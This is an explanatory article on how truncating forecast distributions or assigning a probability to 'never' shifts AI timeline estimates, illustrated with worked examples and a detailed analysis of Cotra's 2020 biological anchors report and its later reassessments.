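# Upper bounds and the probability of "never" in AI forecasting models

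## What cutting a distribution does to a forecast

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Other forecasters prefer "transformative AI", which is defined by how much AI changes the economy or society. Forecasters estimate dates by surveying researchers, running prediction markets, extending trends in test results, or modelling the computation used to train AI systems.

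A careful AI forecast is a probability distribution over possible dates, and the forecaster has to decide where the distribution ends. One author judges that AI could not need more than a certain amount of computation, another ends the chart at 2100, and a third sets aside a 10% chance that the forecast event never happens. These decisions may take up only a line or two of a long document, but they can move the headline date by years through arithmetic that has nothing to do with AI.

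### How a timeline model works

A computation-based model has two main inputs: the amount of computation needed to train a system that reaches the milestone, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the rate at which available computation grows. Because better algorithms achieve more with each operation, modellers usually track effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. The last step is to divide the distance between today's computation and the requirement by the growth rate. Scott Alexander calls this "simple division" in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which explains Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report.

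The division works on a logarithmic scale, where the unit is the order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a milestone needs 10^33 FLOP and that effective compute grows by one OOM a year. The gap is 33 − 23 = 10 OOMs, so the two lines meet after 10 years. In general:

years until the milestone = (OOMs required − OOMs available today) ÷ OOMs gained per year

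Nobody knows the requirement to within a few orders of magnitude, so the modeller uses a distribution instead of a single number, and often does the same for the growth rate. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeats the division thousands of times with values drawn at random from those distributions and counts how often each date comes up.

Where to end the distribution of the requirement is a judgement that data do little to settle. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts to calibrate against and no independent validation of its influential models.

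### One forecast, four ways to end it

Suppose a milestone needs between 0 and 20 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute than exists today, with every value in that range equally likely. If effective compute grows by exactly 1 OOM a year, the probability that the milestone has arrived by year *t* is *t*/20. That gives a 10% chance of arrival within 2 years, a median (the date by which arrival is 50% likely) of 10 years, and a 90th percentile of 18 years.

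Now the modeller decides to do something about every value above 10 OOMs. Half the probability lies up there.

To truncate a distribution, the modeller deletes all values beyond a chosen point and scales up the rest so that the probabilities again sum to 100%. In a simulation, this means redrawing any value that falls outside the bounds until one falls inside, as John D. Cook describes in *Truncated distributions vs clipped distributions* (2020). In the example, the requirement becomes uniform between 0 and 10 OOMs, so the median falls to 5 years and the chance within 2 years doubles to 20%.

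Clipping moves any probability beyond the bound onto the bound itself. A draw of 14 OOMs becomes 10, and so does a draw of 19. The chance within 2 years stays at 10%, and half the probability sits in a spike at year 10. Cook calls such distributions "mostly a nuisance", a by-product of sensors or forms that can only record values within a range. An instrument engineer who commented on Cook's post disagreed, saying his colleagues called the spikes "end buckets" and found useful information in them. In a forecast, readers can see from the height of the spike how much probability lay beyond the bound, which they can't see from a truncated distribution.

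The modeller can also treat anything above 10 OOMs as "this will not happen". The forecast then includes a probability of never, which is a fixed probability that the event doesn't happen at all, or doesn't happen within the period the model covers. The probability of arrival rises to 50% at year 10 and stays there.

The last option is to stop the chart at year 10 and report the remaining 50% as out-of-range probability, "later than year 10", without estimating when or whether the event will happen. Personal forecasts often take this form. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander puts AGI, which he defines as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The other 25% falls after 2045, and he attributes it mainly to "a residual uncertainty that maybe I'm fundamentally wrong about everything". These figures include a median but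 no 90th percentile or average date, so a reader who wants either has to assume how the probability is distributed after 2045.

| Treatment of values above 10 OOMs | Chance within 2 years | Median | 90th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 10% | year 10 | year 18 | year 10 |
| Truncated | 20% | year 5 | year 9 | year 5 |
| Clipped | 10% | year 10 | year 10 | year 7.5 |
| Counted as never | 10% | year 10, only just | none | undefined |
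| Reported as out of range | 10% | year 10 | after year 10 | unknown |

Only truncation changes the near-term forecast. A modeller who truncates the distribution because of an opinion about requirements above 10 OOMs also changes the forecast for year 2, about which they may have no new opinion.

### The rule for truncation

Write F(*t*) for the probability, before any cut, that the milestone arrives by year *t*. A cut removes every date after some point, and those dates held a share *q* of the probability. What remains adds up to 1 − *q*, so restoring the total to 1 means dividing everything by that amount:

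probability by year *t* after truncation = F(*t*) ÷ (1 − *q*)

Every earlier probability therefore grows by the same factor, 1/(1 − *q*). Cutting off the top 10% multiplies them by 1.11, and cutting off the top half doubles them. The new median is the date at which the old cumulative probability was (1 − *q*)/2. For a 10% cut that is the old 45th percentile, and for a 50% cut it is the old 25th, year 5 in the example. The size of the shift in years depends on the distribution's shape. In the uniform example, a 10% cut brings the median forward by one year. If probability is spread more thinly around the middle, the same five percentage points span more years.

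A cut at the bottom makes the forecast later, not earlier. If the modeller removes a lower share *r* as well, the probability by year *t* becomes (F(*t*) − *r*) ÷ (1 − *r* − *q*). Deleting only the first 2 OOMs of the example moves the median from year 10 to year 11. Deleting the first 2 and the last 10 leaves dates spread evenly from year 2 to year 10, with the median at year 6.

Modellers usually cut an input rather than the output, which complicates the rule when the rate of progress is also uncertain. Suppose half the simulated runs progress at 0.5 OOMs a year and half at 2. Without a cut, the chance of arrival within 2 years is 12.5%, and truncating the requirement at 10 OOMs doubles it to 25%, as before. By year 10, the cut raises the chance only from 62.5% to 75%, because the fast runs have covered all 20 OOMs by then with or without it. The chance doubles only up to year 5, when the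 fast runs reach the bound. The last possible date is year 20, since the slow runs need that long to cover 10 OOMs. The latest date in a model's output therefore depends on the slowest rate of progress as well as the upper bound on the requirement.

Truncation can be correct. If the modeller learned for certain that the requirement could not exceed 10 OOMs, the probability within 2 years should be 20% rather than 10%, because ruling out half of the distribution doubles the probability of the rest. But it is unclear whether anyone knows such a limit. Statisticians debated this on Andrew Gelman's blog in 2017, under the post *Computational and statistical issues with uniform interval priors*. The post's example starts with a prior, the distribution a statistician uses before seeing the evidence. This prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which the post truncates to the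 interval from −1 to 2. The mean rises to 0.23, the median rises to 0.17, and the standard deviation falls to 0.73. The centre moves up because more probability lay below −1 than above 2, and the result looks more certain without any new evidence.

The statistician Radford Neal objected in the comments that someone who believes a quantity lies in an interval, and is equally likely to be anywhere in it, should use exactly that prior. He wondered why anyone would use a prior they did not believe when they could sketch the right curve by hand. Gelman accepted the first point. He objected to bounds with no logical or physical basis, and added that another part of the model may be wrong, so that a value that "cannot" occur may then appear in the data. For a quantity that should not be too large, he preferred a bell curve centred on zero to a flat distribution from −10 to 10.

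The post offers an explanation for Neal's puzzle. Scientists say that they expect a value between −5 and 5. When pressed, they say it is probably about 1 and that 10 would surprise them very much. Then they enter hard limits at −5 and 5, which make values they would only have found very surprising impossible, and the estimate differs from the one that limits at −10 and 10 would have given. Stan, the statistical modelling language in question, has a *Pedantic mode* that checks programs for doubtful choices. It reminds users that without a logical or physical constraint "it is very unusual for you to be sure" that a parameter stays inside a range. A separate Stan warning, *Strict or nonsensical parameter bounds*, appears when a program declares both a lower and an upper limit for a parameter. It recommends soft constraints instead, such as a bell curve centred on 0.5 for a quantity that should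 lie between 0 and 1, which thins out beyond those limits without stopping.

AI forecasters use "upper bound" just as loosely. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *What's a good probability distribution family* treats the biological anchors estimate as an upper bound on the computation needed, but explains this as meaning "a high chance that it will come more quickly", which is a soft constraint. In the worked example, a forecaster who thinks 10 OOMs is probably enough might put 75% of the probability below 10 and spread the remaining 25% evenly from 10 to 20. This forecast gives a 15% chance within 2 years and a median of 6.7 years, which puts it between the uncut and truncated forecasts.

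### The rule for "never"

Let *p* be the probability of never, and let G(*t*) be the probability of arrival by year *t* given that the milestone arrives at all. Then:

probability by year *t* = (1 − *p*) × G(*t*)

Assigning probability *p* to "never" multiplies every earlier probability by 1 − *p*, whereas truncation scales them up. If G(*t*) is the probability of arrival by date *t*, given that it happens, the overall median is the date at which (1 − *p*) × G(*t*) reaches one half. This is the 0.5/(1 − *p*) quantile of the conditional distribution. With *p* at 10%, the share that Cotra's report held back at the top of its range, the median falls at the 55.6th percentile. At 20% it falls at the 62.5th percentile and at 40% at the 83.3rd. If arrival, given that it happens, is spread evenly over 20 years, the corresponding medians are 11.1, 12.5 and 16.7 years. Each extra point of "never" delays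 the median more as *p* approaches one half, and above one half there is no median.

If a forecaster gives probability *p* to "never", the probability that AGI has arrived by any given date cannot exceed 1 − *p*, so the forecast has no percentiles above that level. A forecaster who gives 20% to "never" can give a median and a 75th percentile, but not a date by which AGI is 90% likely.

A conditional median, the date by which the event is 50% likely assuming that it happens within the stated period, leaves out *p*. In the worked example, the forecaster who counted everything above 10 OOMs as never has a conditional median of 5 years, the same figure the truncating forecaster published, because dropping the never share and rescaling the rest is the same as truncating. "Year 5" may therefore come from a modeller who thinks AGI within a decade is certain or from one who thinks it is 50% likely,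 and a reader has to find the condition to know which.

A forecast can also set the probability of never to zero without stating it. Contributors to the LessWrong discussion suggested several families of curve for AGI dates. One thought the log-normal, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, was a good first guess but had tails that were too thin at both ends, and listed heavier-tailed alternatives. Another proposed a mixture of several log-normals. However heavy their tails, all of these curves place 100% of their probability on finite dates, so anyone who fits one without adding a separate probability of never has set *p* to 0. Yet the requirement itself may have no finite value, in which case no rate of growth could meet it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge this possibility in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* for the length of task an AI would have to manage before it could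 replace an AI company's software engineers.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models how households would save if they expected AI to shift labour income to the wealthy. Maresca derives the probability of transformative AI arriving in each year from a process that takes an uncertain number of technical breakthroughs. To keep the computation feasible, he stops the distribution at 60 years and moves all later probability to "never", which leaves the probabilities for the earlier years unchanged. Truncating the distribution and rescaling the rest would have raised each of them. Since he finds that interest rates initially rise more sharply when probability is concentrated in the near term, truncation would probably have made that rise sharper. He also notes that "never" in his model can include cases where AGI is invented but doesn't transform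 the economy.

### Means and stand-in dates

A forecast that gives "never" some probability has no ordinary mean date, because "never" is not a date and cannot be averaged with dates. Treating it as infinitely distant makes the mean infinite for any *p* above zero. Koby Lewis recommended medians or percentiles for this reason in a LessWrong post, according to the machine-written digest in PulseAugur's *AI experts clarify AGI timeline definitions, favoring median over mean*.

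Software, however, needs a number in every row, so modellers often enter a distant year for the runs in which nothing happened. Suppose the modeller in the worked example, starting from 2026, counts only requirements above 16 OOMs as never. Those are 20% of the runs, and the other 80% arrive in year 8 on average. If the modeller records the 20% as 2100, which is 74 years away, the mean is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 74 = 21.2 years. If the placeholder is 2200, the mean is 41.2 years. Each year added to the placeholder adds *p* years to the mean (0.2 in this example), so the modeller can produce almost any late average by changing the placeholder.

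The median is 10 years in both versions. It depends only on how many runs finish before it, so marking a run 2100 or 2200 makes no difference. This holds only if the stand-in year is later than the median and *p* is below one half. If the modeller counted everything above 6 OOMs as never, 70% of runs would carry the stand-in, and the reported median would be just that placeholder year, 2100. Percentiles above 1 − *p* fail in the same way. In the 16-OOM version, the 90th percentile is whatever stand-in year the modeller chose.

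### Why evidence cannot restore a zero

A forecaster who uses probabilities consistently revises them by Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A hypothesis with a probability of zero therefore stays at zero, whatever the evidence. Dennis Lindley coined the name Cromwell's rule for the advice to assign probabilities of 0 and 1 only to statements that are logically false or true.

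Truncation assigns zero probability to everything beyond the bound. Suppose that in the worked example 8 years have passed, at the expected 1 OOM a year, and the milestone has not arrived. The untruncated forecast now has its probability spread evenly over years 8 to 20, so the chance of arrival within the next 2 years is 2 in 12, or about 17%. The truncated forecast covers only years 8 to 10, so its probability of arrival within the next 2 years has risen from 20% at the start to 100%.

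Once year 10 passes, every requirement to which the forecaster gave any probability has turned out false, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Strong evidence in year 5 that the requirement was 15 OOMs would not have helped, because it would only have concentrated the forecast near 10 OOMs, the closest value allowed.

Putting a small share of the probability beyond the bound prevents this. If a forecaster gives 1% to requirements between 10 and 20 OOMs and 99% to those below 10, the forecast for the first two years hardly changes, from 20% to 19.8%. After 8 years without arrival, the forecaster is 95% confident of arrival within 2 more. After 10 years without arrival, the 1% has become 100%, spread over the following decade, which gives a usable median 5 years away.

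Counting the excess as "never" also gives zero probability to arrival after the cutoff. With a cutoff at year 10, the forecast is still consistent with the evidence if AGI hasn't arrived by then, but it is contradicted if AGI arrives in year 12. The same would be true if transformative AI arrived in year 61 of Maresca's economy. A forecaster who wrote only "50% later than year 10" would have left open both late arrival and no arrival.

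## Biological anchors (2020): a cut at the bottom and 10% at the top

In July 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, shared a long draft titled *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), which became the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s. It estimates when a developer will be able to afford the computation to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra pictures annual economic growth rising from about 3% to about 30%.

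Her model first estimates the training requirement, the computation a developer would need with 2020 algorithms. It then projects when better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets will let a developer meet it. She deletes the lowest values for the requirement because she thinks existing evidence has already ruled them out. She has no such evidence at the top, so she sets aside 10% of the probability for requirements larger than any her model describes.

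### Six guesses at the training requirement

The human brain is the only proven case of general intelligence, so Cotra uses it to estimate how much computation it would take to train a comparable machine. The answer depends on what counts as "training" a brain, and the medians of her six hypotheses span 13 orders of magnitude.

| Hypothesis | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Probability lost to the low-end cut |
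|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 (10^27 before the cut) | 5% | about 30% |
| Short Horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% | about 10% |
| Genome | Long feedback, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | under 5% |
| Medium Horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | under 5% |
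| Long Horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback over months or years | 10^38 | 15% | under 5% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | under 5% |
| Larger than all six | None | None | 10% | None |

The Lifetime figure starts from 10^24 FLOP, which assumes that a brain performs perhaps 10^15 FLOP a second and that a person takes about 10^9 seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity. Cotra puts the median three orders of magnitude higher because machines learn less efficiently than children. GPT-3, for example, had processed about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that depends on language. The Evolution figure multiplies the computation in all animal nervous systems at any one moment, about 10^25 FLOP a second, by the roughly 10^16 seconds since neurons appeared.

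The three "horizon" hypotheses assume a model about the size of a human brain, and estimate how much training data it would need from how data requirements have grown with size in existing networks. They differ in the horizon, which is how much experience a trainer must observe to tell whether a change improved the model. A trainer can check a predicted word at once, but may need months of simulated experience to check whether a model has become better at learning new skills. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

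Cotra set the weights partly from the top down. She first gave a 90% probability that the compute required would be no more than Evolution implies, then 80% that it would be no more than Long Horizon implies. After she weighed each hypothesis that requires less compute, 15% remained for Long Horizon and 10% for Evolution. She could see how someone might say one third instead of 80%, which would put two thirds of their probability on Evolution or higher requirements and lead to a very different forecast.

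### The cut at the bottom

Some of these distributions are wide enough to include amounts of computation that companies could already buy in 2020. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, had the most computation-intensive training run of 2019, which used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. If a run of that size, or one a few OOMs larger, could produce TAI, Cotra would expect some company to have done it already, or at least to have trained models with massive economic impact. This "efficient markets" argument, as she calls it, counts most against the Lifetime hypothesis, which implies that investors have badly mispriced AI companies.

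She uses this argument to discard probability from low compute requirements. Those below 10^23 FLOP get zero probability, and those above 10^27 keep all of theirs. In between, the discount fades log-linearly. If that means a straight line on the logarithmic scale, a requirement of 10^24 keeps a quarter of its probability, 10^25 keeps half and 10^26 keeps three quarters. At her rough price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a run of 10^27 would have cost $10 billion. She thinks the absence of TAI is only weak evidence against requirements above that level, since nobody would have spent the money to test them. She then rescales the remaining probability in each hypothesis to total 100%.

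This truncation is gradual, and it is better justified than most because Cotra presents it as an approximate Bayesian update on past events. The evidence is indirect, though. DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play StarCraft, so that run doesn't show whether 10^23 FLOP could produce TAI if someone spent it on the right problem. The argument depends on companies having looked for such a problem without finding one.

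Rescaling each hypothesis separately also hides part of the update. The cut removes about 30% of Lifetime's probability. If the modeller only rescales what is left, Lifetime keeps its full weight and the lost probability moves to higher requirements within the same hypothesis. Under Bayes' theorem, Lifetime should lose weight too, because it gave a 30% chance to something that turned out false. Cotra warns that her plotting software hides this loss, and says she allows for it by hand when she sets the weights. Her allowance looks a little generous, because she describes the evidence against Lifetime as almost a factor of 2, while losing 30% of the probability is a factor of 1.4. If she had done the update mechanically and ended at 5% for Lifetime and 20% for Short Horizon, she would have started at about 7% and 21%, a difference of a point or two.

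The cut barely changes the median. It removes about 4% of the combined probability, so the new median is at the 52nd percentile of the old distribution. The cut has a larger effect on the early years. Without it, the model would have assigned about 4% to requirements that companies could already have met in 2020 or soon after, which is large compared with the 8% that the finished model gives to TAI before 2030.

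### The same rule after the training runs of 2025 and 2026

Reapplying Cotra's rule today would raise the floor from 10^23 to about 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. That threshold counts actual operations, while Cotra's scale counts the operations a 2020 algorithm would need, so it has to be converted. Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten puts the gain from better algorithms at 3.0x a year, or about 730x over six years. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is therefore equivalent to roughly 7 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Growing GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP by the retrospective's combined rate of 10.7x a year for six years gives a similar figure, 1.5 × 10^29.

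If the sloping edge keeps its width, it now runs from 10^29 to 10^33. Lifetime's median, 10^28, is below the floor, so that hypothesis loses more than half its probability. Short Horizon's median, 10^31, is in the middle of the slope, so it loses half if its distribution is roughly symmetrical. If Lifetime loses three quarters, Short Horizon loses half and the others lose nothing (which understates the losses for Genome and Medium Horizon), about 86% of the total probability remains. After rescaling, Medium Horizon rises from 30% to 35% and Long Horizon from 15% to 17%. "Larger than all six" rises from 10% to 11.6%, even though there is no new evidence about very large requirements.

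The slope should probably be narrower now. In 2020, a confident company could have spent four OOMs more than AlphaStar cost, and Cotra could ask why none had. By 2026, companies had built giant data centres because they expected AI to be profitable, so investors' behaviour is no longer evidence against a low requirement. There is still good direct evidence, since developers have trained models at this scale and TAI hasn't arrived. That supports the floor, and perhaps a short slope above it in case developers have trained on the wrong things so far. With the floor alone, Lifetime still loses more than half of its probability, and Short Horizon loses only whatever it had below 10^29.

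Alexander is harsher on Short Horizon, for a different reason. He argues that existing systems can already do most tasks that take a person seconds, and that this has not been enough, so he treats the "seconds" version as ruled out. He adds that this makes little difference, because the lowest and highest hypotheses roughly cancel out. A model that keeps only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same dates.

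### Ten per cent for "larger than all of them"

Cotra puts the chance that the 2020 requirement exceeds the Evolution hypothesis at about 10%. This differs from the chance that it exceeds 10^41 FLOP, because the Evolution hypothesis is a wide distribution centred on that number, with about half of its own 10% weight above it. She also reads all six hypotheses broadly, so any training run whose size fits comfortably within a hypothesis counts as that hypothesis coming true. The 10% beyond Evolution covers cases where none of the six works in any form, even for a developer with all the data and simulated environments it could want.

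She says she cannot estimate how much larger the requirement would be in those worlds. On her chart she draws an arbitrary "dummy distribution" to the right of Evolution, because the plotting software would otherwise stretch the six hypotheses to fill 100%. Its position does not affect the dates. In the timeline calculation she assumes that nobody will develop TAI in the rest of the century if the requirement is in this region, an assumption she calls "somewhat conservative".

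She kept the share low partly because machine learning systems could already recognise objects and control movement, abilities that animals evolved under strong selection pressure, after vastly less computation than evolution used. By her figures, the whole AlphaStar training run used less computation than one second of evolutionary history. She also argued that evolution was wasteful, because animal populations were far larger than an efficient search would need and survival is a noisy signal of intelligence. A designer could do better on both. Whether the evolutionary total can serve as an upper bound at all is disputed separately.

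Cotra's last reason concerns experts who doubt that machine learning will lead to TAI. The Evolution requirement is almost 20 OOMs beyond what a developer could reasonably afford in 2020, and she thinks few experts have ever considered a run of that size. Their pessimism about present methods is therefore compatible with the Evolution hypothesis being true. That seems right, but it only stops expert pessimism from counting in favour of a larger share and doesn't explain why the share should be 10%. She thinks 25% would be defensible and says she doesn't see how someone could defend 50% or more.

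Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, summarised the finished model's results as about an 8% chance of TAI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. The model puts 10% of its probability outside its six hypotheses, so each of these probabilities has been multiplied by 0.9. Dividing by 0.9 gives the forecast of the six hypotheses alone, which is 9%, 52% and 87%, with a median of about 2049. The 2052 median is the 55.6th percentile of that forecast, so the 10% share moves the median about three years later.

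If the 10% were raised to 25%, a share Cotra calls defensible, the median would become the 66.7th percentile of the six-hypothesis forecast. The published results don't include the date for that percentile. The curve would reach it in about 2059 if it kept climbing at its 2050 to 2052 pace, and in about 2069 if it climbed evenly from 2052 to 2100. Because the curve flattens over those decades, the date is between the two, or 7 to 17 years later than the headline median of 2052.

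That calculation takes the extra 15 points from all six hypotheses in proportion. It cuts the chance before 2030 from 8% to under 7%, although a forecaster who assigns more probability to enormous requirements has no obvious reason to assign less to small ones. Taking the points from the neighbouring hypotheses instead, all 10 from Evolution and 5 from Long Horizon, would leave the 2030 forecast almost unchanged, because nearly all of it comes from the hypotheses that require the least computation. It would mostly reduce the probabilities for the second half of the century. This is the more natural approach because Cotra's method sets weights from the top down.

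### Impossible, not this century, or not with current methods

Cotra's wording supports more than one reading of the undated 10%. In the timeline calculation it means "not this century". But the requirement she is estimating applies to the architectures and algorithms of 2020, so strictly the 10% is only the probability that scaling up those methods will not be enough. In her section on algorithmic progress, which Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, she explicitly allows for a "breakthrough" that brings the difficulty of training TAI down from "astronomically large" or "impossible" to "broadly feasible".

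The table shows how each meaning changes the forecast. The calculation for the last one assumes that researchers who find current methods hopeless have a 50% chance of discovering another route between 2050 and 2100, equivalent to a 1.4% chance each year.

| Meaning of the share | Size of share | TAI before 2050 | TAI before 2100 | Highest the forecast can ever reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 10% | 47% | 78% | 90% |
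| Impossible | 25% | 39% | 65% | 75% |
| Not this century | 10% | 47% | 78% | 100% |
| Not this century | 25% | 39% | 65% | 100% |
| Not with current methods | 10% | 47% | 83% | 100% |
| Not with current methods | 25% | 39% | 78% | 100% |

Reading the 10% as "impossible" or as "not this century" gives the same probabilities up to 2100 but different ones for 2150, so a chart that ends in 2100 can't distinguish the two. Reading it as "not with current methods" raises the probability for 2100, and raises it more when the share is larger. A forecaster who puts 25% on deep learning falling short, rather than Cotra's 10%, but gives researchers an even chance of finding another method by 2100, also ends up with her 78% for that year.

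Epoch AI reports that Cotra thinks the model overstates the chance of TAI in the near term because it leaves out bottlenecks such as regulation. She also thinks it understates the chance in the long term, because by then researchers will probably have found paths to TAI that don't depend on scaling up the methods of 2020. Her reasoning therefore supports a probability higher than her published 78% for 2100.

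The spreadsheet behind the forecast has two entries for the share of probability on requirements beyond Evolution, one for the start of the projection in 2025 and one for its end in 2100. At least one copy that keeps Cotra's weights has 10% in the first and 3% in the second. The drop looks like an allowance for breakthroughs, and it is hard to reconcile with the unqualified statement that a requirement beyond Evolution means no TAI this century.

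Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and one of the report's fiercest critics, took the same idea much further. By Alexander's account, he argued that if deep learning would pay off only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find a new paradigm before then, so the date had to be earlier either way. This would apply to every world in which current methods are slow, not just the 10% in which they fail. Alexander judges that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date, but that this was because deep learning paid off quickly, and that no new paradigm had replaced it as of 2026. So nobody has yet seen how long another route would take.

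### The caps that flatten the curve

Cotra also puts upper limits on the three things that make computation more available, so even a modest requirement can be out of reach in 2100. These limits lower the 2100 forecast more than the 10% share does.

According to Epoch AI, Cotra limits spending to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, citing precedents such as the Manhattan Project. She starts from a $1 billion training run in 2025 and lets spending double every two years until it reaches the limit. The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by roughly six orders of magnitude, at 10^24 FLOP per dollar. Each hypothesis also has its own limit on algorithmic improvement through 2100. In Part 4 of the report, this limit is 2 orders of magnitude for Lifetime and Short Horizon, 3 for Genome and Medium Horizon, 4 for Long Horizon and 5 for Evolution, and the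 compute requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years until the limit is reached.

Under Medium Horizon, the hypothesis with the largest weight, spending on one training run reaches 1% of GDP in about 2042, at close to $400 billion. It then grows only as fast as the economy, which Cotra puts at 3% a year. Algorithmic progress reaches its limit of 3 orders of magnitude by about 2045, but hardware keeps improving until about 2078.

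| Period | What is still improving | OOMs gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2042 | Spending, hardware, algorithms | 0.42 |
| 2042 to 2045 | Hardware, algorithms, GDP | 0.28 |
| 2045 to 2078 | Hardware, GDP | 0.13 |
| 2078 to 2100 | GDP | 0.01 |

These are straight-line approximations. The model uses S-shaped curves, which change slope gradually instead of at a particular year, but the pattern is the same. A developer gains about 7 OOMs in the first 17 years and about a quarter of an OOM in the last 22. The forecast probability therefore rises more slowly over time, by about 2 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050 and 0.6 a year between 2050 and 2100.

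The caps also set the largest run anyone can afford in 2100. One per cent of GDP would be around $2 trillion, which buys about 2 × 10^36 FLOP at 10^24 FLOP per dollar. By then, the maximum allowed improvement in algorithms has reduced the median Evolution requirement from 10^41 to 10^36 FLOP. So even in 2100, the model gives little better than even odds that the run required under the Evolution hypothesis is affordable.

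This explains the 22% that remains after 2100 in the published forecast. If the full 10% share still counts at that date, the other 12 points come from requirements within the six hypotheses that the caps keep out of reach. If the share has shrunk to 3%, the caps account for 19 points. Either way, most of the 22% represents finite amounts of computation that Cotra's assumptions about budgets and chips keep out of reach through 2100, rather than cases where TAI is impossible. A new route to TAI would help in these worlds too. If researchers had even odds of finding one across the whole 22%, the forecast for 2100 would rise to 89%.

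### How the forecast turned out

By 2026, the rates of progress assumed in the model had proved far too low. According to Astral Codex Ten, effective compute grew by about 10.7x a year between 2020 and 2025. The model had assumed 3.6x, even though Cotra already expected a rapid build-up in that period. The report put the typical compute requirement about 12 orders of magnitude above what developers used in 2020. Closing that gap would take 22 years at 3.6x a year and 12 years at 10.7x.

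Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's model against five years of data. He found that both forecasters had come close on spending and on the price of computation but had left out growth in the length of training runs. Most of the error was in algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year, while they had assumed 30%. With the observed rates, Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030. Correcting the rates moves the date by 13 years, while Cotra's whole 10% share moves it by about 3.

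Cotra had warned readers that she had done very little research on algorithmic trends and had spent the least time on them of the model's four main components. An early critic, in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, had also noticed that most of her effort went into the 2020 requirement and relatively little into prices, algorithms and spending. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much less computation later image-recognition models needed to match AlexNet, a model from 2012. The requirement halved every 16 months, equivalent to 68% more efficiency a year. She then assumed an even slower rate for TAI, arguing that researchers can't optimise directly for something nobody has built, as they can for a narrow benchmark. Alexander thinks the source misled her, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task on which researchers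 had already made most of the gains. Progress was much faster on hard tasks at the frontier.

The caps on algorithmic progress have held up worse than the rates. At 3x a year, five years of progress comes to 2.4 OOMs, more than the 2 OOMs that Cotra allowed Lifetime and Short Horizon for the rest of the century. By 2026 the total is close to the 3 OOMs for Genome and Medium Horizon, and if the pace held, Evolution's 5 OOMs would be used up by about 2031. Efficiency gains on today's frontier models may not carry over one for one to whatever TAI requires, as Cotra herself worried. Still, a cap meant to hold until 2100 should not come under pressure in five years, and these caps behaved like the hard limits that Gelman objected to.

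Faster growth also makes the 10% at the top matter less to the median. That share adds probably less than one OOM at the median, which took three years to cover in Cotra's forecast because the caps slowed growth around 2050. At 10.7x a year, developers gain slightly more than one OOM annually, so they would cover it in under a year. A share for "never" delays the median by years only if growth is slow where the median falls. The share would still limit the probability that the forecast could reach by 2100.

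Slower rates would have pushed the forecast later. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, about hardware costs, spending on training runs and algorithmic efficiency. They put the most expensive training run at about $35 million, while Cotra had assumed $1 billion for 2025. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* combined these slower rates with Cotra's own distribution for the 2020 requirement, which moved the median from 2050 to around 2090. Alexander notes that by 2022 Cotra had moved her own date earlier, to 2040.

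## Is the computation of evolution an upper bound?

Cotra assigned a 10% probability to training requirements larger than those in her Evolution hypothesis, and a share that small makes sense only if evolution provides a fairly firm upper bound. The argument for this bound is that natural selection produced human intelligence by trial and error, so engineers with as much computation should do at least as well. Critics reply that the estimate leaves out much of what evolution needed, or that it provides little information about the methods AI developers use.

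### From worms to 10^41 FLOP

Cotra gets 10^41 FLOP by multiplying the time since the first neurons by the computation all animals perform per second. She dates the first neurons to the origin of animals, about 600 million years (roughly 10^16 seconds) ago. She bases the computation on nematodes, tiny worms of which between 10^20 and 10^22 are alive at once. At 10^4 FLOP a second each, 10^21 worms perform 10^25 FLOP a second. The world's 7 billion people, at 10^15 FLOP a second each, perform about 7 × 10^24, slightly less than the worms. For most of history there were far fewer people, so she treats the average ancestor as a worm. Every input is rough, and the worm count alone spans two orders of magnitude.

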